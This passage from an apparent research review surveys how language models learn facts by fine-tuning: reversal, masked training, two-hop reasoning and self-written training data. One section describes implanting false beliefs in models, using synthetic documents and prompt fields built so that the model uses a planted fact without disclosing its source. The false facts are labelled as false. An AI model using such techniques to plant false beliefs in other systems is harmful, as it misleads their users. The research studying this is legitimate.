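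Reverse training did much worse here than in Golovneva and colleagues' experiments. It also scored only 18.0 on forward questions about the biographies, so the model learned little it could use in either direction. Pan and colleagues applied it without paraphrases, which may partly explain the poor results.

The reported results come from whichever checkpoint in each run did best on the test questions, which inflates the scores of every method. But this doesn't explain the advantage of masked fine-tuning. Curves fitted to its Wikipedia scores level off at about 93 for forward questions and 88 for reversed ones, compared with 63 and 36 for ordinary training with paraphrases in the same order.

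Pan and colleagues also tested whether the model benefited merely from varied text in the prompt. When they replaced the blanked copy with random tokens, performance fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. A copy with no blanks also failed, because the model could repeat it without learning anything.

### What happens when the name is never a blank

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which part of masked training makes reversal possible. They call the first item in a fact the source and the second the target, so Dora Pellick is the source and Port Hallam is the target. They used four benchmarks:

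- Simple Reversal, with 20 relations between 1,000 invented entities
- Nonsense Entities, with comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon"
- Fictional Celebrity, with the invented names and descriptions from the original experiments
- Semantic Structure, with the nonsense versions of real categories and their properties

For Simple Reversal, they trained small models from scratch. For the others, they used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) for masked prediction and Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) for ordinary training and masked fine-tuning. The training data gave some facts in both directions, to teach the models that the relations were reversible, but gave the test facts only in the forward direction.

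Ordinary training scored near zero on reversals, while both masked methods did better on all four benchmarks. The table gives their accuracy on three of the benchmarks, and the results when the researchers never masked the source.

| Benchmark | Masked prediction | Masked fine-tuning | Source never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
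| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't cleanly compare the objectives on the last two benchmarks, because BERT and Gemma also differ in size, design and pretraining. The last column is stronger evidence. The researchers still blanked out the relation and the target, so the models still trained on filling in blanks using words from both sides. But the models never had to predict the source from the target, and they completely lost the ability to reverse facts.

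On Simple Reversal, masked fine-tuning produced some correct reversals as long as the source was sometimes used as a blank. Masked prediction was less reliable, working consistently only when both the source and the target were used as blanks.

Another test showed that a model can use a word during training without learning to produce it. The researchers trained a masked-prediction model with the target always visible, and it scored 0% when asked for the target in the original, forward direction. In the lighthouse example, the model would have used "Port Hallam" many times to predict "Dora Pellick" but would still fail to complete "Dora Pellick designed the lighthouse at".

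The successful models had learned more than an association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model that had only associated the names might complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The successful models never made this mistake, and gave the source only when the wording made it the right answer, even though they had never trained on the reversed version of that fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that this could count as generalisation, whatever is happening inside the model.

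Golovneva and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier finding that models like BERT also show the reversal failure. The new experiments may have succeeded because they included other facts in both directions, but those facts weren't enough on their own, since ordinary training failed with them too.

### One stored fact or two?

A model that can answer in both directions might store one fact and use it either way, or it might store each direction separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse, taken just before the answer, or at the blank for BERT. They measured distance by the angle between the two states and averaged it over 20 facts. The states were far apart after both kinds of masked training, which suggests that the models store each direction separately.

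Distance alone can't settle this, because a model might have a standard way to convert one state to the other, much as adding 3 takes 2 to 5 and 12 to 15. The researchers therefore subtracted the state for each reversed fact from the state for the original. They also subtracted the states for other facts, then trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. A linear probe classifies a state by a weighted sum of its numbers.

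After masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. After masked prediction, it mainly failed to distinguish a fact and its reverse from two facts with the same source. The researchers found no sign of a common step for reversing facts and concluded that the models had probably stored the two directions separately.

The probe detects only patterns that a weighted sum can separate, so it could miss a more complicated relationship. The distances are hard to interpret because one state has to lead to "Port Hallam" and the other to "Dora Pellick", so the states would differ somewhat even if both drew on a single stored fact. The two analyses also conflict, since facts are grouped more strongly by their source under masked fine-tuning according to the distances, but under masked prediction according to the probe. The evidence for separate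 entries is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence that the source must sometimes be a blank.

### Diffusion models and their reversals

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in a row of blanks over several steps, in any order. They train on texts with a random share of the words blanked out, so they often have to predict an earlier word from a later one. But in "____ designed the lighthouse at Port Hallam", the clue is to the right of the blank, while in a reversed question it is usually to the left, so it isn't obvious why practice with one should help with the other.

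*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* offers an explanation for a model with a single layer. If we treat each name as one token, the support that "Port Hallam" gives to "Dora Pellick" as the answer is

support = attention × stored link

When the model fills in a blank, the weight it gives to "Port Hallam", called attention, depends on the positions of "Port Hallam" and the blank. The stored link is how strongly "Port Hallam" makes the model predict "Dora Pellick", and it is the same at every position. Training on the forward sentence with "Dora Pellick" blanked out strengthens this link. The model can then use it to answer a reversed question, as long as it still gives "Port Hallam" enough attention when "Port Hallam" is on the other side of the blank.

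Next-word prediction strengthens only the link from "Dora Pellick" to "Port Hallam". The strength of the reverse link is a separate number, which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' suggestion that the two directions are stored as two entries.

The researchers tested the explanation on pairs of letters such as "d" and "D", with zeros in the other positions. In training, the lowercase letter always came first. With sequences of ten symbols, a one-layer diffusion model recovered the lowercase letter 99.3% of the time in this order and 43.1% in the reverse order. An ordinary one-layer model scored 99.8% and 0%.

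They then changed how the diffusion model represented position. Reversed accuracy fell to 11.5% when position altered the content each token passed on, and so the link. Accuracy rose to 99.8% when position affected attention only by a fixed amount for each distance. These results support the theory, but the letters have no relation to invert, so the test doesn't show how a model learns that "designed" and "was designed by" are inverses.

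Larger models show a similar advantage. After training on facts from the T-REx dataset stated in one direction, LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 92.3% of forward questions and 81.5% of reversed ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.3% and 2.8%. On questions about real parents and children, LLaDA's reversed scores were only 48.3% and 43.7%, depending on the direction of training.

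In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat a similar result as evidence that diffusion models still suffer from the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B", then on matching questions. They also tested a remedy that blanks out whole names, adds some reversed facts and trains the model on inverse relations.

| Question | Right answer | LLaDA | LLaDA with the remedy |
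|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% | 49.8% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% | 26.3% |

The second question has the same direction as the training statement, but LLaDA did worse on it than on one of the reversed questions, so much of its difficulty here came from the wording. About 27% of the errors that He and colleagues analysed also involved garbled names, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn.

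Their results for companies and chief executives are clearer evidence of a reversal failure. After training from company to chief executive, LLaDA correctly answered 83.7% of direct questions and 77.8% of reworded questions in the same direction, but only 0.3% to 0.4% of reversed questions. The remedy raised the reversed scores, but they stayed below 3%.

He and colleagues blame imbalanced data, but their training schedule may also have contributed. LLaDA made three passes over the statements with random blanks, then fifty passes over questions in which only the answer was blank. It therefore never had to predict the company for most of its training, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reversal fails completely when the source is never a blank. LLaDA did better on parents and children with the same schedule, perhaps because it already knew about some of these real families from pretraining.

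### Corrupting the words that come before

*KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the overfitting that happens when a model repeatedly trains on the same document. On each pass, the method replaces randomly chosen input tokens with blanks or random words, but the model still has to predict the original text. Saito and colleagues had similarly used random words on film articles so that the model couldn't depend on any one earlier word.

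The researchers trained Mistral 7B on two technical books, descriptions of 24 invented companies and a set of facts about little-known subjects. Another language model graded its closed-book answers. Average accuracy was 13.8% before training, 17.6% after ordinary training and 27.7% after training with random words. When asked about the founder of an invented publisher, the model given ordinary training named Emily Carter, a graphic designer, while the one trained with blanks correctly named Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher.

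The gains were much smaller in other models. The version with blanks raised the average from 17.8% to 19.9% for Qwen3-14B, and from 13.9% to 14.8% for Llama 2 7B. For Mistral, corrupting 15% to 30% of the tokens usually worked best. Substituting plausible words and blanking out keywords both did worse on average than simple random corruption.

Corruption also worked well with generated text. The table shows results for Mistral on the company descriptions, using blanks. The cost includes generating the extra text. EntiGraph is Yang and colleagues' rewriting scheme.

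| Training text | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with blanks | Cost, ordinary training | Cost, with blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.6% | 27.6% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrases | 27.4% | 43.4% | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| EntiGraph | 36.1% | 53.1% | 14.8 | 14.8 |

Training on the original text with blanks worked as well as training on paraphrases, at less than a sixth of the cost. Blanks also added 16 or 17 percentage points when the model trained on generated text, so they provide some benefit that rewriting doesn't.

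Pulivarthi and colleagues didn't test reversed questions, and there is little reason to expect an improvement on them. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* also found that adding noise to the input helps ordinary models when data is scarce, but doesn't close the gap with diffusion models. The diffusion models' advantage required more computation.

### Other benefits and the cost of masked training

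The forward scores on Wikipedia show that masked fine-tuning helps with more than reversal. Pan and colleagues also applied it to worked maths solutions, blanking out parts of each solution in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.2 3B scored 68.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 73.5% after masked fine-tuning. In the other three comparisons, the gain was between 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points.

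The blanked copy roughly doubles the length of each training example and the computation per step. In the Wikipedia experiment, memory use rose from 38 to 51 gigabytes, but each step took only 19% longer. Pan and colleagues say that faster learning makes up for the extra computation, but the rates they report for Wikipedia are lower than those of every other method they compared. The clearer advantage is that nobody has to generate paraphrases. Diffusion models also need more computation to answer, because they can't reuse earlier computation as ordinary models do.

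Models also seem to learn facts better by filling in blanks than by doing some other tasks. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* compared tasks that contained the same facts and found that models retained 48% of them after training to answer questions and fill in blanks, but only 17% after training to translate and 20% after training to convert text into a structured data format. All the models did much worse when they had to apply the facts more broadly.

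## Can a model reason from facts it learned by fine-tuning?

Masked training and input corruption can make a single fact easier to recall, but many questions require a model to combine a new fact with another one. Lampinen and colleagues tested a simple case of this with syllogisms, and the model usually did much better with the text in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied the problem with thousands of facts from a biomedical and an academic database.

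### Chained questions about genes and drugs

The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on single questions and answers, such as these:

- Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo? IGFBP3
- Which drug targets the gene or protein IGFBP3? Mecasermin

They then asked a chained question that requires both facts: "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" They also asked intersection questions, such as which protein carries both the drugs Acitretin and Propiolactone, after training the model on each drug separately. Before training, the models could answer at most 6% of a sample of the questions about single facts, so nearly all the facts were new to them.

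Dai and colleagues define two measures:

accuracy gap = accuracy on single questions − accuracy on combined questions

time lag = passes needed to answer a combined question − passes needed to memorise its facts

The accuracy gap is measured at the end of training. The lag is counted from the first of ten passes in a row after which the model answers the combined question correctly. It excludes questions the model never learns to answer.

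To measure the lag, they trained a separate copy of the model for each question, on only the facts it needed. With LoRA, Qwen2.5-3B took about 11 passes to memorise the facts behind a chained question. When it also learned to answer the question, that took about six more passes. By the end of training, it answered 32% of the chained questions. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA raised this to 61%, but two Llama models stayed at around 30% with either method.

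Training on 1,000 facts at once is closer to learning from a real document. After learning the biomedical facts this way, Qwen2.5-7B answered 99.6% of the single questions but only 12.4% of the chained ones. It answered 77.4% of the intersection questions, probably because the answer to each is also the answer to the two training questions it combines. Neither larger models nor more facts closed the gap on chained questions. Accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% in tests with 100 to 10,000 facts and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

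### Copying a state from one layer to another

A model that fails a chained question might still have the necessary information somewhere in its layers. To look for it, Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching:

1. Give the fine-tuned model the chained question and save its internal state at the word "embryo" after one layer, such as the 21st.
2. Give the same model the same question again, but overwrite its state at "embryo" after another layer, such as the 14th, with the saved one.
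3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the model now answers "Mecasermin".
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The table shows results for the biomedical chained questions. As a control, the researchers inserted states from unrelated questions. They also asked the unpatched model to write out two reasoning steps.

| Model | Single questions | Chained questions | Chained, with written steps | Chained, with an unrelated state | Chained, with self-patching |
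|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Self-patching copies a state between layers of the same model as it reads the same question, so it adds no outside information. The rise from 12.4% to 50.4% therefore suggests that the 7B model had stored many of the facts but couldn't use them at the right point in its processing. If the model links "embryo" to IGFBP3 only in a late layer, the layers that could link IGFBP3 to Mecasermin may already have run. Self-patching worked best when it copied a state into the middle layers, from either a later or an earlier layer.

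The 50.4% is an upper bound on what moving states could achieve. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, which makes 784 layer pairs, and a question counted as recovered if any pair produced the right answer. Someone who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which pair to use. With so many attempts, some successes may also be luck. The unrelated states don't fully control for this, because the researchers only inserted them at the layer they came from, which allows far fewer attempts. A more convincing control used about 500 cases where the model had memorised the facts but failed the chained question. Patching at the first entity's name scored 0.64, compared with 0.14 at a random position.

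Dai and colleagues turned this finding into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation. While the model trains on the single questions, an extra term in the loss pulls its state halfway through the layers towards its state three-quarters of the way through:

loss = loss on the answer + λ × distance between the middle and late states

The distance applies only at the entity's name in the question, and λ sets its weight. On chained questions, the method raised accuracy from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 8.5% to 16.6% for the 1.5B version, with little change in memorisation. Two Llama models gained less than three percentage points. The method therefore achieves only a small part of the gain that self-patching suggested was possible. In a pilot, pulling the middle state towards an earlier layer also helped, so the benefit may not depend on making facts stored in too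 late a layer available earlier.

### Two facts without written steps

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) had already found a more complete failure. They invented 693 sets of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions about each fact, worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the sets, they also trained the models on two-hop questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born, with both direct and step-by-step answers. They tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 sets.

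When the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although they knew the individual facts almost perfectly. In the two models whose loss could be measured, it was about the same on the right answers as on randomly shuffled ones, so there was no sign of partial learning.

When the models could write out their steps, they answered most of the same questions correctly. Once a model has written "Hay", it can recall where Hay was born as it would for a single question. Written steps helped less in Dai and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen2.5-7B reached only 39.0%. Balesni and colleagues' models had been trained on step-by-step answers about other people, while Dai and colleagues' had been trained only on single questions. Dai and colleagues also marked answers wrong if they lacked the required label.

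Balesni and colleagues tested whether the model failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. They trained only the first 12 or so layers of Llama 3 8B on facts like Russ's marriage, and only the next 12 on facts like Hay's birthplace. The model still answered at about chance level. This counts against the simplest version of Dai and colleagues' explanation, since putting the facts in the right order was not enough.

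The models did better than chance when both facts were in the prompt, or when the facts had appeared together in one training document, which can teach the model a direct link from Russ to Showing. The models also did better when only the first fact was new. After training on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 20% of questions such as who created that language. It had learned about 65% of the second facts in pretraining. The model had no direct link to these answers, so it must have combined a new fact with an old one.

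### Why the second fact is harder to use

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest why it matters which fact is new. They trained small models from scratch on symbols that stood for entities and relations. The training data contained every fact on its own, but two-hop questions about only some of them. The models eventually learned to use a fact as the first step even if they had only seen it alone, but they could use a fact as the second step only if it had been the second step of a question in training.

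When a model learns "Hay was born in Showing" as an isolated fact, its lower layers process the name "Hay" and then retrieve the birthplace, so the upper layers only have to output it. In a two-hop question, the lower layers first have to work out "Hay" from "Russ's spouse". The upper layers then have to retrieve the birthplace, which they never learned to do. Zhang and colleagues reduced this failure on two-hop questions by passing the model's internal state through the same layers twice, so that the lower layers could look up the second fact on the second pass. Self-patching may work partly for the same reason, since copying a later layer's state to an earlier layer lets the layers in between process it again.

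Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes the problem to how fine-tuning stores the first fact. Suppose a model learns that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. It can name her country, but when asked for that country's head of state, it may name the leader of her old country or just repeat "Japan". Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the word "Japan" without making the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" work like the name Japan in a longer question. This resembles Jang and colleagues' finding that the model's state before an answer determines which forms of a question it can answer.

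To test this, Shi took the model's state from reading the new entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and inserted that state at the phrase that referred to the country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on how the model had learned the new fact, to 54–55%, so the model's knowledge of the second fact was intact.

Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the loss that pulls the model's internal state at such phrases towards its state for the entity's name. On 213 two-hop questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, 27% with added reasoning examples and 71% with LEGIBLE. Dai and colleagues' method scored 23%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 54% on the same questions about the original facts. On Balesni and colleagues' questions that combine new and old facts, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49%, compared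 with 67% when the question named the entity directly.

In Shi's chained questions, the second fact always came from pretraining, and the new entity was always one the model had already learned about. Dai and colleagues' chained questions used two newly trained facts, so their method's poor score on Shi's questions doesn't contradict their own results. It's also unclear how well LEGIBLE would work on a document about an unfamiliar company, since the model would have learned little about the company's name beforehand.

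### Working out a city from its distances

Fine-tuned models can make some inferences that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and direction between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337", which in one case was Paris. The training data never gave its real name or country, and included only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't pick the nearest one.

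After fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred to choose a common food from the city, giving the right answer a probability of 57% even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

In another test, the model trained on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 to a number. It could often write a function's definition and work backwards from an output to an input. It was much worse at applying one function to the result of another, scoring only six percentage points above the baseline, even though its training included examples of this with other functions.

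Training on the examples worked better than putting them in the prompt, which is the opposite of the usual result for new facts. However, the prompt held at most 200 examples, and the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing. Treutlein and colleagues also chose tasks to show what training could do.

The training objective helps explain why these inferences succeed. Linking City 50337 to Paris lowers the loss because the model can then use its knowledge of geography to predict thousands of distances. But combining Russ's marriage with Hay's birthplace doesn't help the model predict either fact. This fits the explanation in *Latent learning* that models mostly learn what the training task requires. Once the model has linked the city to Paris, a question about its food combines a newly learned first fact with a second one the model already knew. Balesni and colleagues' models could sometimes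 answer two-hop questions of this kind.

The ability was unreliable. When the training data mixed two functions without naming them, GPT-3.5 beat its baseline at identifying the pair but still did poorly overall. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models.

### Forty thousand documents about one false fact

In synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, and another model trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this method to teach Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

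For each fact, the researchers began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which that fact was true. A language model listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then planned, wrote and revised them. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama for each fact on 40,000 of these documents (about 20 million tokens), mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

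They tested 24 facts in several ways:

- Practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven
- Questions about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial kitchens
- Rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment
- Direct challenges, including a four-turn debate with another model

The models used most of the false facts in all of these tests. Telling a model that its training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, lowered its agreement with the false facts only slightly. Longer reasoning, tested on Qwen3-32B, didn't consistently lower it.

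Implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge were much less robust. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The researchers also trained probes to tell implanted false facts from true ones from the model's internal state. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's original training.

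These results are weaker evidence of reasoning than they appear. The description of the false world included some of the fact's implications, so the documents may have stated consequences that the tests covered. The models could also write long answers, while Balesni and colleagues' models had to answer immediately.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found less transfer with documents on factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. Training changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but it did not change answers to loosely related questions or behaviour in practical tasks. The difference may be partly because an attitude to the gig economy has less definite consequences than an oven temperature.

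### A false fact in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed in that field before the document, and tested it on facts not in the training data.

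An answer counted as a success only if the model used the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 facts, and to 86% with 10,000 facts. When the original model used a false fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from, so much of the improvement comes from the model no longer mentioning the prompt.

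On questions about consequences and rough estimates, this model used most kinds of fact nearly as often as models trained on 10,000 documents about the fact. It was less consistent when a user pushed back. Slocum and colleagues had found the same weakness when an ordinary prompt supplied false facts. A model can therefore reason easily with a fact in its prompt, but it is more likely to keep using the fact when challenged if it was trained on it.

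### Amount, variety and the kind of inference

Slocum and colleagues tried between 500 and 40,000 documents per fact, and the false fact usually began to influence answers at between 2,000 and 10,000. For the more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps worked about as well as using more distinct documents. For one of the least plausible, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the model's agreement with the fact from 80% to 50%.

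Sutradhar and Roger found that increasing the number of documents per fact had a smaller effect when the tested fact was in the prompt. In a test with 40 training facts, the success rate on new facts was 21% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The documents only needed to teach the model how to use a fact in the prompt, not the tested facts themselves. The number of different training facts mattered more than the number of documents about each one.

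Varying the training documents had its clearest effect on indirect questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. These paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for tasks and inferences that depended on the fact. It also helped if the documents agreed with the description and stated the fact clearly. Making them more realistic mattered much less.

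However, varied wording alone does not teach a model to combine facts. Balesni and colleagues trained models on 30 wordings of each question, but the models still scored at chance on two-hop questions they had to answer immediately. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* with 100,000 invented people like those in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, each with a friend and an enemy. They trained small models from scratch on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. For people they had seen only in separate biographies, the models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about a single fact, but about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born.

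The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people, in nine combinations of formats. On two-hop questions about these people, accuracy reached 76% with the best combination. Statements that named the friend didn't help on their own, but ordinary sentences that left out the friend's name, as the questions did, raised accuracy to 54%. For everyone else, accuracy never rose above 2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations for particular people, not a general way to combine facts.

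Examples of reasoning may transfer better when they accompany plain facts. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on a mixture of single facts and multi-hop examples worked better than training on either alone for questions that involved at least one fact missing from the examples. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) found that continued pretraining gave three 7-billion-parameter models only limited gains on multi-hop questions about real events from 2024, and that training on questions and answers worked better.

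The kind of inference therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text. Models do best when the inference helps them predict the training data, as with City 50337, or when the documents may already state the conclusion, as with the false facts. They can sometimes combine a new fact with one from pretraining. They struggle most to combine two newly learned facts without writing anything down, and more documents are unlikely to help unless some connect the two.

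## How well do self-written questions and answers work?

A separate language model wrote the documents that taught models false facts, but a model can also write its own training data, because it can usually answer questions about a text in its prompt. It writes questions and answers with the text in its prompt, then trains on them without the text. The aim is for the model to answer from memory what it could previously answer only by reading.

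### Seventy-five invented news items

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tested this on 75 invented news items, with 15 each on mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events. One item defines a new operation called addiplication, which turns x and y into (x + y) × y. Another reports that an astrophysicist has found a Morse code signal from an alien civilisation.

Each news item has five multiple-choice questions, written almost entirely by hand. Many ask for a consequence of the news, such as the addiplication of 3 and 4 (which is 28) or whether we are alone in the universe. The wrong options usually include one that a model would be likely to choose if it hadn't learned the news.

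The experiments used six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. With the news in the prompt, the models with at least 3 billion parameters did well, while the two smallest often failed. These larger models did much worse when they were instead trained on the news alone, as a reply to requests such as "Tell me more about addiplication".

With the news in its prompt, each model then generated three kinds of training data: paraphrases, paragraphs about the news item's implications, and questions with answers. Each kind had 1,024 training examples per news item. The researchers fine-tuned the models on this data with LoRA for four passes.

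### From a definition to a training question

One of the mathematical items defines the "sumgit transform" of a function f:

g(n) = log(f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n))

The model reads this definition and writes a question that would test whether someone knows it. A program then asks for more questions on different aspects, up to ten in all. In a new conversation, the model receives the definition again with one of the questions. Its instructions are to reason step by step and answer as if it already knew the news, without mentioning the news. The program saves the question and answer as a training example, without the definition. The loss is computed only on the answer.

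A 7-billion-parameter model generated a question about what follows for f if g is constant. The answer starts by restating the definition, which is useful because the definition appears nowhere earlier in the training example, so the model has to learn it to predict the answer. The reasoning then shows that f(n+1) is zero for every n, so every value of f after the first is zero. But the conclusion is only that f is zero after some unspecified point.

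A more serious flaw is that the question never mentions the sumgit transform, so without the news item, g could be any function. Training on this example teaches the model to give the definition when asked about g, but doesn't link the definition to the name. Park and colleagues had noticed the same flaw when they tried using OpenAI's reasoning models to write the test questions, which was one reason they wrote the questions themselves.

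The other kinds of data had different weaknesses. One paraphrase of the definition changed only "defined as" to "given by the expression". One paragraph of implications listed possible uses for the transform in epidemiology, finance and other fields, but included no calculated values.

### Where the questions helped most

Questions and answers were consistently the best of the three kinds of data. For mathematics and coding, training on them brought the larger models close to the accuracy they reached with the news in the prompt. The gains were smaller for discoveries, records and events, where the models still did better with the news in the prompt.

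Paraphrases were much less useful. In one comparison with the 14-billion-parameter model, Park and colleagues found that paraphrases were ineffective, while implications and questions each significantly improved performance. Paraphrases did help in Ovadia and colleagues' experiment, where the test questions asked for facts stated in the articles. Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases worked well for direct questions but poorly for inferences.

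The samples suggest a possible reason for the difference between subjects. One generated question was about the environmental impact of Japan Airlines' supersonic jet service, and the service itself was the invented news. The answer discussed fuel, noise and the ozone layer. A model could predict most of this from general knowledge once the question had mentioned the service, so training on the example would do little to teach it the news. A question about a new mathematical operation is less likely to reveal the operation's definition.

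The reported accuracy comes from the best checkpoint in each run, which somewhat inflates the results for every method. The overall pattern is the same at the final checkpoint, except that accuracy after training on the news alone nearly always fell to zero. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so these models had probably stopped giving answers in the required format.

Larger models might do better because they write better questions or because they learn more from them. To separate these explanations, Park and colleagues trained every model on the questions written by every other model. Good results on mathematics and coding required both a capable learner and good data. A strong model trained on a weak model's questions could still do better than the weak model.

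### When the answer is already predictable

When Park and colleagues added a short exchange containing the news to the start of each training example and left the generated question and answer unchanged, the models learned almost nothing from the generated data. This happened with all three kinds of data and at every model size. The researchers call it contextual shadowing.

Their explanation is that the news makes the answer easy to predict. If an example defines addiplication before asking for the addiplication of 3 and 4, the model can work out the answer from the definition. The loss is then low, so training does little to store the definition in the weights.

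The same problem could affect ordinary documents. A textbook usually defines a term and then uses it for several pages, so a model may learn little about the definition from the later uses. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that splitting enlarged documents into single sentences improved learning. But a model that trains only on separated facts may not learn to use its prompt well. In the *Latent learning* experiments, models were much worse at using retrieved documents when their training data had no texts stating a relation in both directions.

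In many of Park and colleagues' runs, training on news also made the model worse at answering questions with the same news in its prompt, even as it became better at answering them from memory. They call this the curse of overexposure. It occurred with both ordinary fine-tuning and training on generated data, but longer training often reversed it. They could not identify the cause.

Other experiments have found effects in both directions. Ovadia and colleagues also found that fine-tuning lowered Mistral's score with retrieval, but in Pulici and colleagues' experiment it sharply raised open-book scores, largely because the adapters learned to extract answers from any text. Anyone combining fine-tuning with retrieval therefore needs to measure the open-book score again after training.

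### Rewarding useful study notes

Park and colleagues used fixed instructions to generate their data. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, instead trained a model to write more useful data. Their method, SEAL, is a loop:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five sets of notes, usually lists of the passage's implications.
2. The program trains temporary copies of the model on each set, using LoRA.
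3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program keeps the set of notes that led to the best answers and trains the original model to write notes like these.
5. The loop starts again with new passages.

The temporary copies store the passage, while the original model learns how to write notes. The researchers ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, using 50 passages in each. They then tested the method on 200 other passages, with 974 questions from SQuAD. They trained a fresh copy on each passage in one test and a single copy on all 200 in the other. The table gives closed-book accuracy from the first version of the paper (June 2025).

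| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before the loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after the loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. Training on the notes helped, and two rounds of the loop made the notes more useful, although the improvement was smaller when the model learned 200 passages at once.

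There is only weak evidence that a much smaller model using SEAL writes better training data for itself than GPT-4.1 does, although this apparent result is why the comparison attracted attention. In the revised version of the paper, GPT-4.1's notes did slightly better on 200 passages (59.4% against 58.2% for SEAL), according to SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a summary on a company website. SEAL still led by 0.7 percentage points on single passages. With 974 questions, both differences amount to about a dozen answers or fewer.

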